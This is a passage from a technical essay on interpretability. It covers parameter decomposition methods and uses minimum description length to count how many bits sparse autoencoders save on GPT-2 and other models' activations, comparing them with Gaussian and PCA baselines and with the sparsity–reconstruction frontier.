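4. At the same time, push the components towards adding up to the original weights, and penalise those that are complicated.

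A component is simple if it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one takes 2,000 numbers to specify instead of a million.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network maps 40 input features into 10 dimensions and then recovers them, using a matrix of 10 rows and 40 columns, one column per feature. APD found components that matched the columns almost perfectly in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means identical), though they were about 6% too short. This decomposition shortens the description of what happens on each input, because when one feature is active, a single column of 10 numbers is enough to explain the output. It doesn't compress the weights, since 40 columns of 10 numbers are the same 400 numbers as the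 original matrix.

A second network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so every neuron helped compute several functions. APD found a component for each function. To check the components, the team switched off half of them at random. The output hardly changed if the component for the active input stayed on, and usually changed a lot if it didn't. Some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common in a third network, which spread the same task over two layers.

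These results suggest instead defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Giraffe" would not be a feature of the second half of the drawing network, because no mechanism there responds specifically to giraffes. "Cat or car" would not be a feature of a network that handles cats and cars separately, though an SAE could in principle have a direction for it.

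APD was practical only for toy networks, because every component is as large as the whole network and the researcher has to guess well how many components each input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. A small learned function predicts each piece's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the network's output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty pushes all the importances towards 0. Because the pieces shrink by different random amounts, two large pieces that cancel each other out can't pass as unimportant, as they could if the method always removed both together. The method recovered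 the known mechanisms in all of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

Random trials can miss the rare combination of removals that breaks the network. The next version of the method, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), searches for the most damaging combinations and trains against them. The team applied it to a real but small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. Many of the pieces had understandable roles, including some that spanned several attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The pieces were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input) and balanced sparsity and accuracy better. The team also used them to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. This is good evidence that the pieces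 correspond to something the model uses. However, Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote that calling them the true mechanisms requires accepting that networks outside toy settings have true mechanisms.

The data to compress could also be gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method called local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs these gradients to look for sparse directions among the weights.

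Moving from activations to mechanisms doesn't fully remove the influence of the input data. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, and each input has one non-zero entry, then each input uses one column of the matrix. The columns are simple, they add up to the whole matrix, and one of them is enough for any input. This is also true of a random matrix, so parameter decomposition needs the same comparison with randomised networks as SAEs do.

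### Compressing behaviour

One can also ignore the network's insides and try to shorten a description of its behaviour. Gross and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024. Their proposal, as Braun and colleagues summarise it, is to measure how well someone understands a network by how much that understanding shortens proofs about what the network does.

Suppose a network should report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One can prove how often it is right by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which is the counterpart of the bit map. If someone can show that the network works by comparing numbers two at a time, it may be enough to check the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs. A wrong explanation of the network will not support a valid proof, whereas a description of a feature can be plausible and still wrong. But the proof is about the network's behaviour, so it supports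 a claim about a particular feature only if it relies on that feature.

Dennett chose behaviour as the data for beliefs, and Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald recently made the same choice for grammar. They argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in both people and language models. On this view, a grammatical theory can be real because it predicts which sentences people accept and produce, even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they answered 25 commentaries on that article, two of which concern real patterns.

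The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald's article reverses Dennett's picture. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, but in language the underlying system is complicated and the theory is neat. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life's gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to the belief, yet attributing it to them helps predict what they will say.

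This answers the complaint about the Game of Life better than the question about location. A rule of grammar that shortens the description of a body of text is a pattern in the text, and it would be there even if the only network reading the text had random weights. A rule that shortens the description of what a trained model accepts and produces is a pattern in the model's behaviour. Neither fact shows that the rule shortens the description of the model's activations or weights. This may not matter to a linguist who wants to predict sentences, but it does matter to someone who claims to have found a feature inside the model.

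The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who is sympathetic to the real-patterns view, thinks that Futrell and Mahowald undersell what interpretability can contribute, and that it could test in detail which algorithms a model has learned. Futrell and Mahowald agree that interventions are the most promising method. They cite an example in which changing particular parts of a network revealed structure shared by related constructions where a word such as "what" stands in for a missing part of the sentence. But they expect less clean answers than Millière hopes for, partly because a sufficiently flexible interpretability tool can find structure that isn't in the network. A two-part code gives some protection against this, because a more flexible tool usually takes more bits to specify, and those bits count against the pattern.

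## Counting the bits a sparse autoencoder saves

An SAE replaces a list of numbers with a much longer list, so any saving in bits has to come from sparsity. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 768 activations per token at each layer, and a typical SAE for it has about 25,000 features. Nearly all of these features' strengths are zero, so a sender only has to report the nonzero ones. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) was the first paper to work out this saving in full as a way of judging SAEs.

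### The sender and the receiver

Suppose someone wants to send a friend the activations a network computed on a large body of text. The friend's copy may contain errors below an agreed tolerance, ε. The sender runs each activation vector through the SAE's encoder and sends the resulting strengths. The sender also sends the decoder, which the friend uses to turn the strengths back into approximate activations. This is a two-part code, with the decoder as the model.

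The sender transmits the decoder only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the text gets longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that there is enough text to ignore it. Their upper limit on the number of bits per token is then

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits per strength and D is the number of features in the dictionary. For each active feature, the sender needs log₂ D bits to say which one it is and B bits to say how strong it is. Inactive features take no bits.

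By this measure, an SAE can be too sparse. Lowering L0 without increasing the error usually requires a larger dictionary, and each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit to the name of every active feature. For an SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7-bit strengths, doubling the dictionary saves bits only if it removes at least three active features.

The formula wastes bits if some features or strengths are more common than others. A better code rounds the strengths to a fixed set of levels, including zero, and uses short messages for common levels. If pᵢₐ is the share of tokens on which feature i is at level a, the average number of bits per token is

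H = −Σ pᵢₐ log₂ pᵢₐ

summed over all features and levels. The sum treats every feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can also understand each feature separately.

Their procedure for choosing an SAE has five steps:

1. Choose ε. It can limit the reconstruction error, or the damage to the network's predictions when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations.
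2. Train SAEs of various sizes and sparsities that stay within ε.
3. Round the strengths more and more coarsely, and stop before the error exceeds the tolerance.
4. Calculate the entropy H of each SAE from its rounded strengths.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

The team tried this on images of handwritten digits, and the SAE that gave the shortest description was neither the sparsest nor the least sparse. But the procedure only compares SAEs with one another, so even the shortest description could be longer than one that uses no SAE. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs. The team suggested making entropy part of the training loss instead. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained this way, whose features are either on or off.

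### Earlier counts

Researchers in signal processing had applied MDL to sparse dictionaries more than a decade earlier. Ramirez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, cut photographs into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and described each patch as a sum of a few learned ones. Their formula covers everything a receiver needs to make an exact copy: the dictionary, the coefficients and the remaining error in every pixel. With a dictionary of 250 learned patches, new photographs took 4.1 bits per pixel on average, compared with 8 for the raw pixels.

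This shows that the photographs contain patterns, but general-purpose formats such as PNG also compress photographs losslessly without a learned dictionary. Description length also did not clearly favour one dictionary. On a single test photograph, three versions of the method produced dictionaries of 170, 34 and 20 patches, which took 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel respectively.

The idea reached interpretability with Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes. One note suggests defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". It treats the activations for many tokens as one large table and looks for two smaller pieces of information whose product is that table: a table of strengths and a table of directions, called the dictionary. To measure the information in these two tables, the researchers sorted the entries into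 100 bins and added up the bits an efficient code would need. A larger dictionary takes more bits, but it allows sparser strengths, which take fewer bits.

The researchers tested this on artificial data, made by projecting sparse lists of numbers into 32 dimensions. Dictionaries with the correct number of directions gave the best combinations of low error and low information. Anthropic wrote that a similar result on real data would be significant evidence that real features exist. But later that year, Bricken and colleagues reported that the totals for a real network did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed.

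### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate their formula with an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. They use 7 bits per strength, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because strengths are never negative.

| Description | Calculation | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| A separate feature for every possible activation vector | 7 × log₂ (50,257¹²⁸) | 13,993 |

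Raw activations can be negative, so they should arguably have an eighth bit each, which would raise their total to 6,144. There is a bigger error in the last row, which describes the sparsest possible SAE, with exactly one feature active on every token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training text came in sequences of 128, so this dictionary needs an entry for each of the 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences, and naming one takes 1,999 bits. By the formula, the total should be 1 × (7 + 1,999), or 2,006 bits. When a reader asked about this below the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, the team confirmed that it had multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them.

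The corrected figure of 2,006 bits is still higher than the SAE's 1,405, as the team pointed out. But it is much lower than the 5,376 bits for the raw activations, although this dictionary is only an enormous lookup table. Even 2,006 is too high. Each name identifies a whole sequence of 128 tokens, so the sender could transmit it once for all 128 activation vectors, using only 15.6 bits per token. That amounts to sending the text to someone who can look up the activations, much like sending it to someone who already has the network.

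The lookup table therefore easily beats the SAE if we don't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Only the table's size rules it out, since it would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A smaller table with entries only for the tokens in the data would fail because, like the codebook for Dennett's six frames, it would contain the whole bit map.

### What the dictionary costs

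At 8 bits per weight, the SAE's dictionary of 25,000 directions, each with 768 numbers, takes about 154 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the total saving exceeds the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages of text. Researchers train SAEs on millions or billions of tokens, so ignoring the dictionary's size seems harmless here, but it would matter if the SAE saved much less per token.

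Using 8 bits per weight is also somewhat arbitrary. Weights are worth storing more precisely when there is more data, because an error in a weight affects more tokens. A standard rule in MDL is to use ½ log₂ N bits per weight for N data points, which gives 8 bits for about 65,000 tokens and 15 bits for a billion.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use this rule in the most complete formula so far. Their features are blocks, which are groups of directions that become active together, so that a feature can vary in several ways. The description of an activation vector has four parts:

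- which blocks are active;
- the coordinates within each active block;
- the remaining error, sent only as precisely as the tolerance requires;
- the dictionary, divided by the number of tokens.

On activations from DINOv3, an image model, the best descriptions with one type of block used two to four directions per block and were shorter than descriptions with single directions. Blocks save bits mainly in identifying which directions are active. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block contains four directions, the dictionary has 16,384 directions, and naming the 32 in those active blocks individually takes about 330 bits.

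*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) leaves the dictionary out of the count on purpose. The sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, so its parameters "do not count toward the rate". The rate is L0, which also leaves out the length of the names and the precision of the strengths. By this measure the lookup table would be ideal, with one active feature and no error, so something else has to limit the size of the dictionary.

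Even with a small dictionary, this measure can favour the wrong features. Mencattini and colleagues made artificial data from four known directions and trained an SAE with only three features, at most two active at once. The features started close to the true directions, but training turned them into mixtures of those directions because the mixtures gave a lower error.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the strengths as the rate. This is convenient because SAE training already penalises that sum, but it isn't a number of bits. Measuring the same activations in units half as large would double the sum.

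### A code without features

The GPT-2 comparison has another problem, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The raw activations are exact, but the SAE's reconstructions account for only 93% of the variance. A fair comparison would allow the description of the raw activations the same error.

Suppose that the 768 activations are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a share δ of the variance may remain as error, the smallest possible number of bits per activation is

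½ log₂ (1/δ)

For δ = 0.07 this is 1.92 bits, or about 1,473 bits per token. This Gaussian code uses only the mean and variance of the activations, with no features, and is only 5% longer than the SAE's 1,405 bits. The SAE now saves only about 69 bits per token, so it takes about 2.2 million tokens to save as many bits as the dictionary takes to encode. If the precision of the weights increases with the amount of data, as in the standard rule, it takes about 3 million.

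One can also make the comparison fair by requiring both descriptions to give an exact copy, as Dennett does when he lists the dots that break the bar code pattern. The sender must then also transmit the SAE's errors. If the raw activations really need all 7 bits each, each error needs about 1.92 bits fewer, because the errors have only 7% of the variance. The errors therefore take about 3,903 bits per token. Adding the SAE's 1,405 bits gives a total of 5,308, only 1.3% less than the bit map.

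The SAE's code can be made shorter, however, because the formula specifies an order for the 65 active features that doesn't affect the reconstruction. A code that identifies only the set saves log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, which lowers the total to about 1,102. The savings over the Gaussian code then offset the bits needed to store the dictionary after about 410,000 tokens. The entropy version gives about 1,107 bits if all features are equally common, and would give about 952 if 1% of the features accounted for half of the activity.

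The figure for the Gaussian code is also a theoretical limit. A simple method that rounds each number separately and then uses short messages for common values needs up to a quarter of a bit more per number, or nearly 1,670 bits per token.

But real activations are correlated, and a code without features can exploit this too. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, and the sender can transmit the coordinates along these directions instead of the original numbers. The best way to divide the bits is to set a common level of error. Directions that vary more than this get enough bits to bring their error down to that level, and the rest get none. *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026) describes such a code for the vectors that represent parts of an image. With 256 bits per vector, only 153 of the 512 directions get any bits,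 and with 1,024 bits all of them do.

For GPT-2, storing the PCA directions at 8 bits per number would take about 4.7 million bits, or 3% of the bits needed for the SAE's dictionary. Fel and colleagues' formula reduces to this code when no blocks are active, because the whole activation vector then counts as error. A baseline without features would therefore be easy to add to their comparison.

Correlations can make a large difference. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. To account for 93% of the total variance there, a sender could ignore the other 767 directions and transmit one coordinate in about 2.3 bits. The share of variance explained can therefore be a nearly worthless measure of accuracy. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the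 total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The GPT-2 result doesn't settle the earlier example, which concerns another layer and perhaps activations prepared differently.

Delisle and Tan therefore measured the error outside the dominant direction and compared SAEs with two forms of PCA. One uses the same 64 directions for every token, and the other chooses the best 64 for each token. The SAE for GPT-2 had 64 active features out of 3,072, so all three methods use the same number of coefficients, but they don't use the same number of bits. The bit counts in the table assume 7 bits per feature strength, 8 bits per PCA coefficient (which can be negative) and a code that ignores order.

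| Method | Variance missed outside the dominant direction | Estimated bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, same 64 directions for every token | 54% | 512 |
| PCA, best 64 directions for each token | 36% | 826 |
| SAE | 14% | 892 |

The SAE beats the adaptive form of PCA, since it misses less than half as much variance with only 8% more bits. But a good Gaussian code would also use directions beyond the top 64. The first row implies that the top 64 directions contain 46% of the variance outside the dominant one. The Gaussian code does worst if the variance is spread evenly among these 64, and evenly among all the others. Even then, it would need only about 906 bits per token to match the SAE's error, including about 8 for the dominant direction. The two codes therefore use almost the same number of bits, even before counting the SAE's larger dictionary. The real spread is surely less even,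 which would help the Gaussian code, while the SAE could gain from unequal feature frequencies. Deciding between them would require measuring both codes on the same activations.

SAE features therefore beat the bit map for GPT-2 under these assumptions, given enough text, but this is weak evidence for the features because a code without them beats it by a similar margin. Both descriptions can capture real patterns by Dennett's criterion, since correlations between activations are patterns too. To show that features capture something more, one has to compare them with the best available description that doesn't use them.

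### Comparisons with other compressors

Some published comparisons help separate the learned dictionary from other sources of the saving. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with PCA on two sets of vectors that describe the Earth's surface, with one vector per map pixel. With 16 coefficients per pixel, SAEs explained more variance than the first 16 PCA directions. Choosing the best 16 PCA directions for each pixel closed 67% of this gap on one set and 50% on the other. At least half of the SAE's advantage therefore came from choosing different directions for each pixel, rather than from learning better ones. However, recording which directions were chosen also takes bits, and a comparison at equal numbers of coefficients leaves these out.

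Engineers who use sparse codes to save memory or bandwidth count bits, but often against an easy baseline. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that exchange internal vectors. Its formula, like that of Ayonrinde and colleagues, counts the bits needed for the name and strength of each active feature. A message has 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers. With 16 of 4,096 features active per vector, 12-bit names and 16-bit strengths, it takes about 57,000 bytes, compared with 2.1 million for the original. This 37-fold saving is measured against an original that uses 32 bits per number. Rounding each number to 8 bits would already make the message four times smaller, without any features.

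Such figures often leave out the dictionary as well. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports a fourfold reduction in a language model's key-value cache, the store of vectors that lets the model avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. This figure excludes the memory for the dictionary, which is reasonable if the goal is to load less data at each step, but not if it is to find out whether the dictionary captures a real pattern.

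*Lexico* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), which also compresses key-value caches, offers the most direct comparison with generic compressors. It learns dictionaries of 4,096 directions and searches for a good sparse combination for each vector, instead of using an SAE's encoder. On school mathematics problems, language models kept 90–95% of their original performance with 15–25% of the memory. At equal memory, *Lexico* outperformed several methods that round each number separately. Learned dictionaries can therefore beat the simple compressors that engineers use, at least when memory is very limited.

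Kim and colleagues also tested how much learning the dictionary matters. With dictionaries of 1,024 directions and 32 active at a time, they measured a relative error of 0.17 for their own method, 0.20 for an SAE and 0.27 for random directions. The random dictionary has the largest error, but it takes very few bits to send because a short program can generate it.

All three codes are also far from the theoretical limit. In the storage format that Kim and colleagues use, a vector of 128 numbers takes 98 bytes, or 784 bits, with 32 active directions. An ideal Gaussian code could match the SAE's error with about 300 bits, even if the numbers were independent and had equal variance. The rounding methods that did worse than the learned dictionaries are much less efficient than this ideal code, so the comparison doesn't show that the dictionaries would do better than the best description without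 features.

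## Choosing how much error to tolerate

An SAE can give a short, rough description of activations or a longer, more accurate one. Dennett's two bettors, Jones and Brown, face the same choice. Jones predicts each next dot in frame E from the bar code pattern, which is wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is more real. Jones replies that this is a matter of taste, since his simpler pattern also makes money and takes far less work.

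Suppose every bet wins or loses one dollar. Jones gains an average of 34 cents per bet and Brown 90 cents, so Jones gets richer if he can bet more than about 2.6 times as often as Brown. Brown's total description, however, is shorter unless his rule is more than 565 bits longer than Jones's, because encoding the exceptions in 900 dots takes about 823 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown. This margin grows with the amount of data, so with enough data Brown has the shorter exact description, though Jones may still prefer his pattern for betting.

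### The frontier

For a dictionary of a given size, allowing fewer active features means accepting more error. Researchers usually train several SAEs with different values of L0 and plot the error of each. The SAEs with the lowest error at each L0 form a curve called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Researchers generally consider one training method better than another if its curve is lower. The person training the SAE chooses an operating point on the curve by setting λ in the training loss or k in a top-k SAE, but the curve itself provides no basis for that choice.

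The error alone doesn't help us choose either, because by that standard a bigger and denser SAE is always better. On the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary, let more blocks be active or put more directions in each block.

### A tolerance chosen in advance

In the procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues, someone first fixes the tolerance, ε. MDL then selects both a dictionary size and an L0.

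For their test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team fixed the mean squared error at 0.0150 and looked for SAEs of various sizes that reached it. About 5 bits were enough to record the strength of each active feature, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and their description length grew in proportion to that number (L0). Their features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Wide dictionaries needed few active features, but each took more bits to identify, and the features looked like near-copies of whole digits from the data. The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where the features were longer strokes that several digits can share.

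This is encouraging, because nothing in the bit count refers to strokes. But the team judged the features by eye, on very simple images and at a single tolerance. The count also left out the dictionary, which matters for a data set this small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 8 bits per number, storing every thousand features adds about 105 bits per image. Naming ten active features out of 1,000 and giving their strengths takes about 150 bits. Counting the dictionary would favour narrower SAEs, and it might even favour fragments over strokes.

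The researchers chose the tolerance themselves. Fel and colleagues tried to derive one from how the activations are used. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to linear probes, simple models that predict an answer from the activations. The probes classified images and divided them into regions almost as well as long as the rounded activations accounted for about 80% of the variance. For depth estimation, the rounded activations had to account for about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of the accuracy.

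The same activations therefore have at least two reasonable tolerances, depending on the task. Some conclusions hold at both, such as the advantage of blocks over single directions. However, an SAE could do more harm than rounding with the same total error, because rounding spreads its error over all the numbers, while an SAE might concentrate its error on one rare feature that a task needs.

### Charging for the error in bits

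We can avoid choosing a tolerance by making the sender transmit the errors as well. The sender then has to transmit large errors if the SAE is sparse and many feature strengths if it is dense. The total message is shortest at a sparsity somewhere in between.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the three terms of its training loss as the bits needed to encode the errors, the feature strengths and the dictionary. The dictionary term adds up each feature's greatest strength, so a feature that is never active adds nothing.

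Converting squared error to bits requires an assumption about the noise. If the errors are normally distributed with variance σ², encoding an error of r takes r²/(2σ² ln 2) bits plus a term that doesn't depend on r. Halving the assumed σ makes the first term four times as large, which favours a denser SAE. Choosing σ therefore amounts to choosing how much error to tolerate.

The sender can avoid this by fitting σ² to the SAE's actual errors. Each number then takes ½ log₂ σ² bits plus a constant that depends on the precision. The constant is the same for every SAE, so the precision doesn't affect the comparison as long as the errors are much larger than the rounding step.

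In the earlier GPT-2 example, each token has 768 activations, and each active feature takes about 21.6 bits. An extra active feature shortens the total description if it removes more than 3.8% of the remaining error. The SAE's 65 active features bring the error down to 7% of the variance, an average reduction of 4.0% of the remaining error per feature. If the weaker features remove less than the average, as seems likely, the description would be shorter with fewer than 65. If the code ignores the order of the features, the 65th takes about 15.6 bits and has to remove only 2.8% of the remaining error.

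This method gives a definite answer, but it treats all errors of the same size as equally important. A large error in one direction may have no effect on the network's output, while a small error in another may change it substantially.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a more general way to separate regularity from noise. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, works out its properties. A model here is a finite set of possible data that includes the actual data. The sender describes the set and then gives the position of the actual data in a list of the set's members, which takes log₂ of the number of members in bits. For each limit on the length of the set's description, the structure function gives the smallest number of bits needed for the position.

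For example, 90 of the 900 dots in frame B break the bar code pattern. The table again assumes that the rule takes 40 bits, which now include the exact number of exceptions.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out frame B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame of 900 dots | about 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Bar code with exactly 90 exceptions | 40 | 418 | 458 |
| The same, with the exceptions in the top half listed | 251 | 207 | 458 |
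| Frame B alone | 458 | 0 | 458 |

The first 40 bits of the model shorten the second part by 482 bits. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the second part by only one bit, because the model is just copying noise. The simplest model that reaches the lowest total is therefore the bar code with 90 exceptions. Information theorists call such a model the minimal sufficient statistic. It sets the tolerance at 90 wrong dots, so nobody has to choose the number.

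de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, applied a version of this theory to images and text. They used the output size of an ordinary compressor in place of Kolmogorov complexity, and searched for the best rough copy at each size. A copy that is too short loses structure as well as noise, and one that is too long includes noise. The method removed noise well, but it was slow.

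Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a program can approach the best model by finding shorter and shorter two-part descriptions, but can't reliably estimate how well a model fits. They also prove that a structure function can have almost any shape. Frame B's curve bends sharply at 40 bits, but the curve for activations might bend gradually, with no obvious boundary between structure and noise.

For an SAE, this approach means sending the errors too, and choosing the simplest SAE if several tie for the shortest total length. It sets an error tolerance for the whole data set, which isn't the same as finding individual patterns. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, gives two reasons why.

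Their first reason is that the structure function separates all the regularity in the data from all the noise at once, whereas scientists usually study partial patterns. Geneticists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where the letter C is often followed by G. Knowing where these are is useful, but far from enough to reconstruct a genome. The same objection applies to a single SAE feature. The minimal sufficient statistic for a set of activations might well include a regularity for Arabic script, but it would not identify that regularity separately.

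The other reason is that some patterns seem to include noise. In the worm *C. elegans*, about 10% of the genome has clusters of the letters A and T roughly every ten letters. Suñé and Martínez think it is partly an accident that the interval is ten and the letters are A and T, so these details would count as noise. This reason is less convincing, because an accident that recurs throughout a tenth of the genome can shorten the description, and it would then count as regularity under the structure function, whatever its origin.

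### The wrong L0 can give the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that moving along the frontier can make features wrong, as well as change how much detail they capture. They built artificial activations from known directions at right angles to one another. One test had five true features, with two active on average, and the first tended to appear together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, its features for the other four directions each picked up some of the first during training.

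When the other features instead tended to appear without the first, they picked up a negative amount of it. Similarly, a language model's feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

A larger test had 50 true features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with that L0 recovered them. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, yet the mean squared error was only 2.73. The correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so anyone comparing these two SAEs on a frontier plot would reject the correct one. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many of the features were still right. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training found the true features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

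Mencattini and colleagues explain why mixing true features can lower an SAE's error at the same L0. Suppose that the true directions have length one and are at right angles, and that every SAE feature matches exactly one of them. Each active feature then removes one unit of squared error, so L0 plus the error always equals the average number of true features present. If that number is three and L0 is two, the error is one. A mixed feature can remove more than one unit, because it can stand for two true features that often occur together.

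The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. Mixtures that share features point in similar directions, and in the artificial data the average similarity between pairs of directions was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a labelled concept, peaked near 200.

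Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their features are often mixtures. But the figure of 200 isn't precise. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0 values, and at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low.

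They also object that MDL can't choose an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same error. This is true if the tolerance is fixed, since the tolerance then largely determines L0 at a given size, but not if the errors count as bits. In the artificial data, if each feature's strength takes 7 bits, going from 5 to 11 active features adds about 76 bits per vector and removes the error. The correct L0 of 11 therefore gives a shorter total than an L0 of 5 if sending the errors would take more than 0.76 bits for each of the vector's 100 numbers.

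With real activations, though, the L0 that gives the shortest description could be well below the one at which features best match concepts that people have labelled. In the GPT-2 example, raising L0 from 65 to 200 would add nearly 2,000 bits per token, even with the code that ignores order. To make up for this, the extra features would have to reduce the error from 7% of the variance to 0.2%, which seems unlikely. But GPT-2 is a different model, and 200 may not be the right L0 for it.

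### Whether the frontier predicts usefulness

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, had slightly worse reconstruction than the leading types at the same L0, but they did best on five of the eight measures when L0 was in the usual range of 40 to 200. The original type of SAE had the worst reconstruction, but it was the best at identifying a concept from a single feature when L0 was above 200.

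No L0 was best for everything. Sparser SAEs often had more interpretable features, but denser ones worked better for changing one fact without disturbing another, such as changing the country a model gives for Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language Parisians speak. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for their two models.

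Some of these measures have since turned out to be poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six, including one added after the original benchmark. Two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best failed the audit. Both delete the features most closely linked to a concept. When they deleted 500 features, scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. One also ranked a perfect SAE for artificial data below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

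Matryoshka SAEs still lead on the other three measures, one of which Chanin did not audit, so their advantage is less well established than it first seemed. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets, based on the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had used. Even this measure separated SAEs of the same type poorly. It is therefore fairly clear that the frontier is a poor guide to usefulness, but much less clear what should replace it.

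### Two descriptions of one activation

An activation can have more than one description even when the dictionary, L0 and error are fixed. Suppose three features have directions related by d₃ = d₂ − αd₁, ignoring for simplicity the rule that each direction has length one. Strengths of (1, 1, 0) give the activation d₁ + d₂, and strengths of (1 + α, 0, 1) give the same vector. Both descriptions use two features and have no error, so they tie on a standard SAE's two criteria. Accepting whichever description the encoder returns would make the choice depend on the encoder, and the same dictionary can work with many different encoders.

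Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, contains an example in which three features of a layer 16 SAE approximately satisfy the equation with α = 0.01. According to the features' automatically written labels, one description of the activation is entirely about symbols, while the other is about expressing an inability to do something. But d₂ and d₃ are almost the same direction because α is so small, so the disagreement may come mostly from inaccurate labels.

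Counting bits usually decides between the two descriptions. Suppose that α is 3 and that, when feature 1 is active, its strength is 1 a quarter of the time and 4 only one time in 64. An efficient code uses 2 bits for the common strength and 6 for the rare one. The first description is then shorter unless sending feature 3 takes at least 4 fewer bits than sending feature 2. Two descriptions can still have the same length, so counting bits doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If the tolerance is above zero, many slightly different sets of strengths will also be accurate enough, though most will take more bits.

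### Features at different operating points

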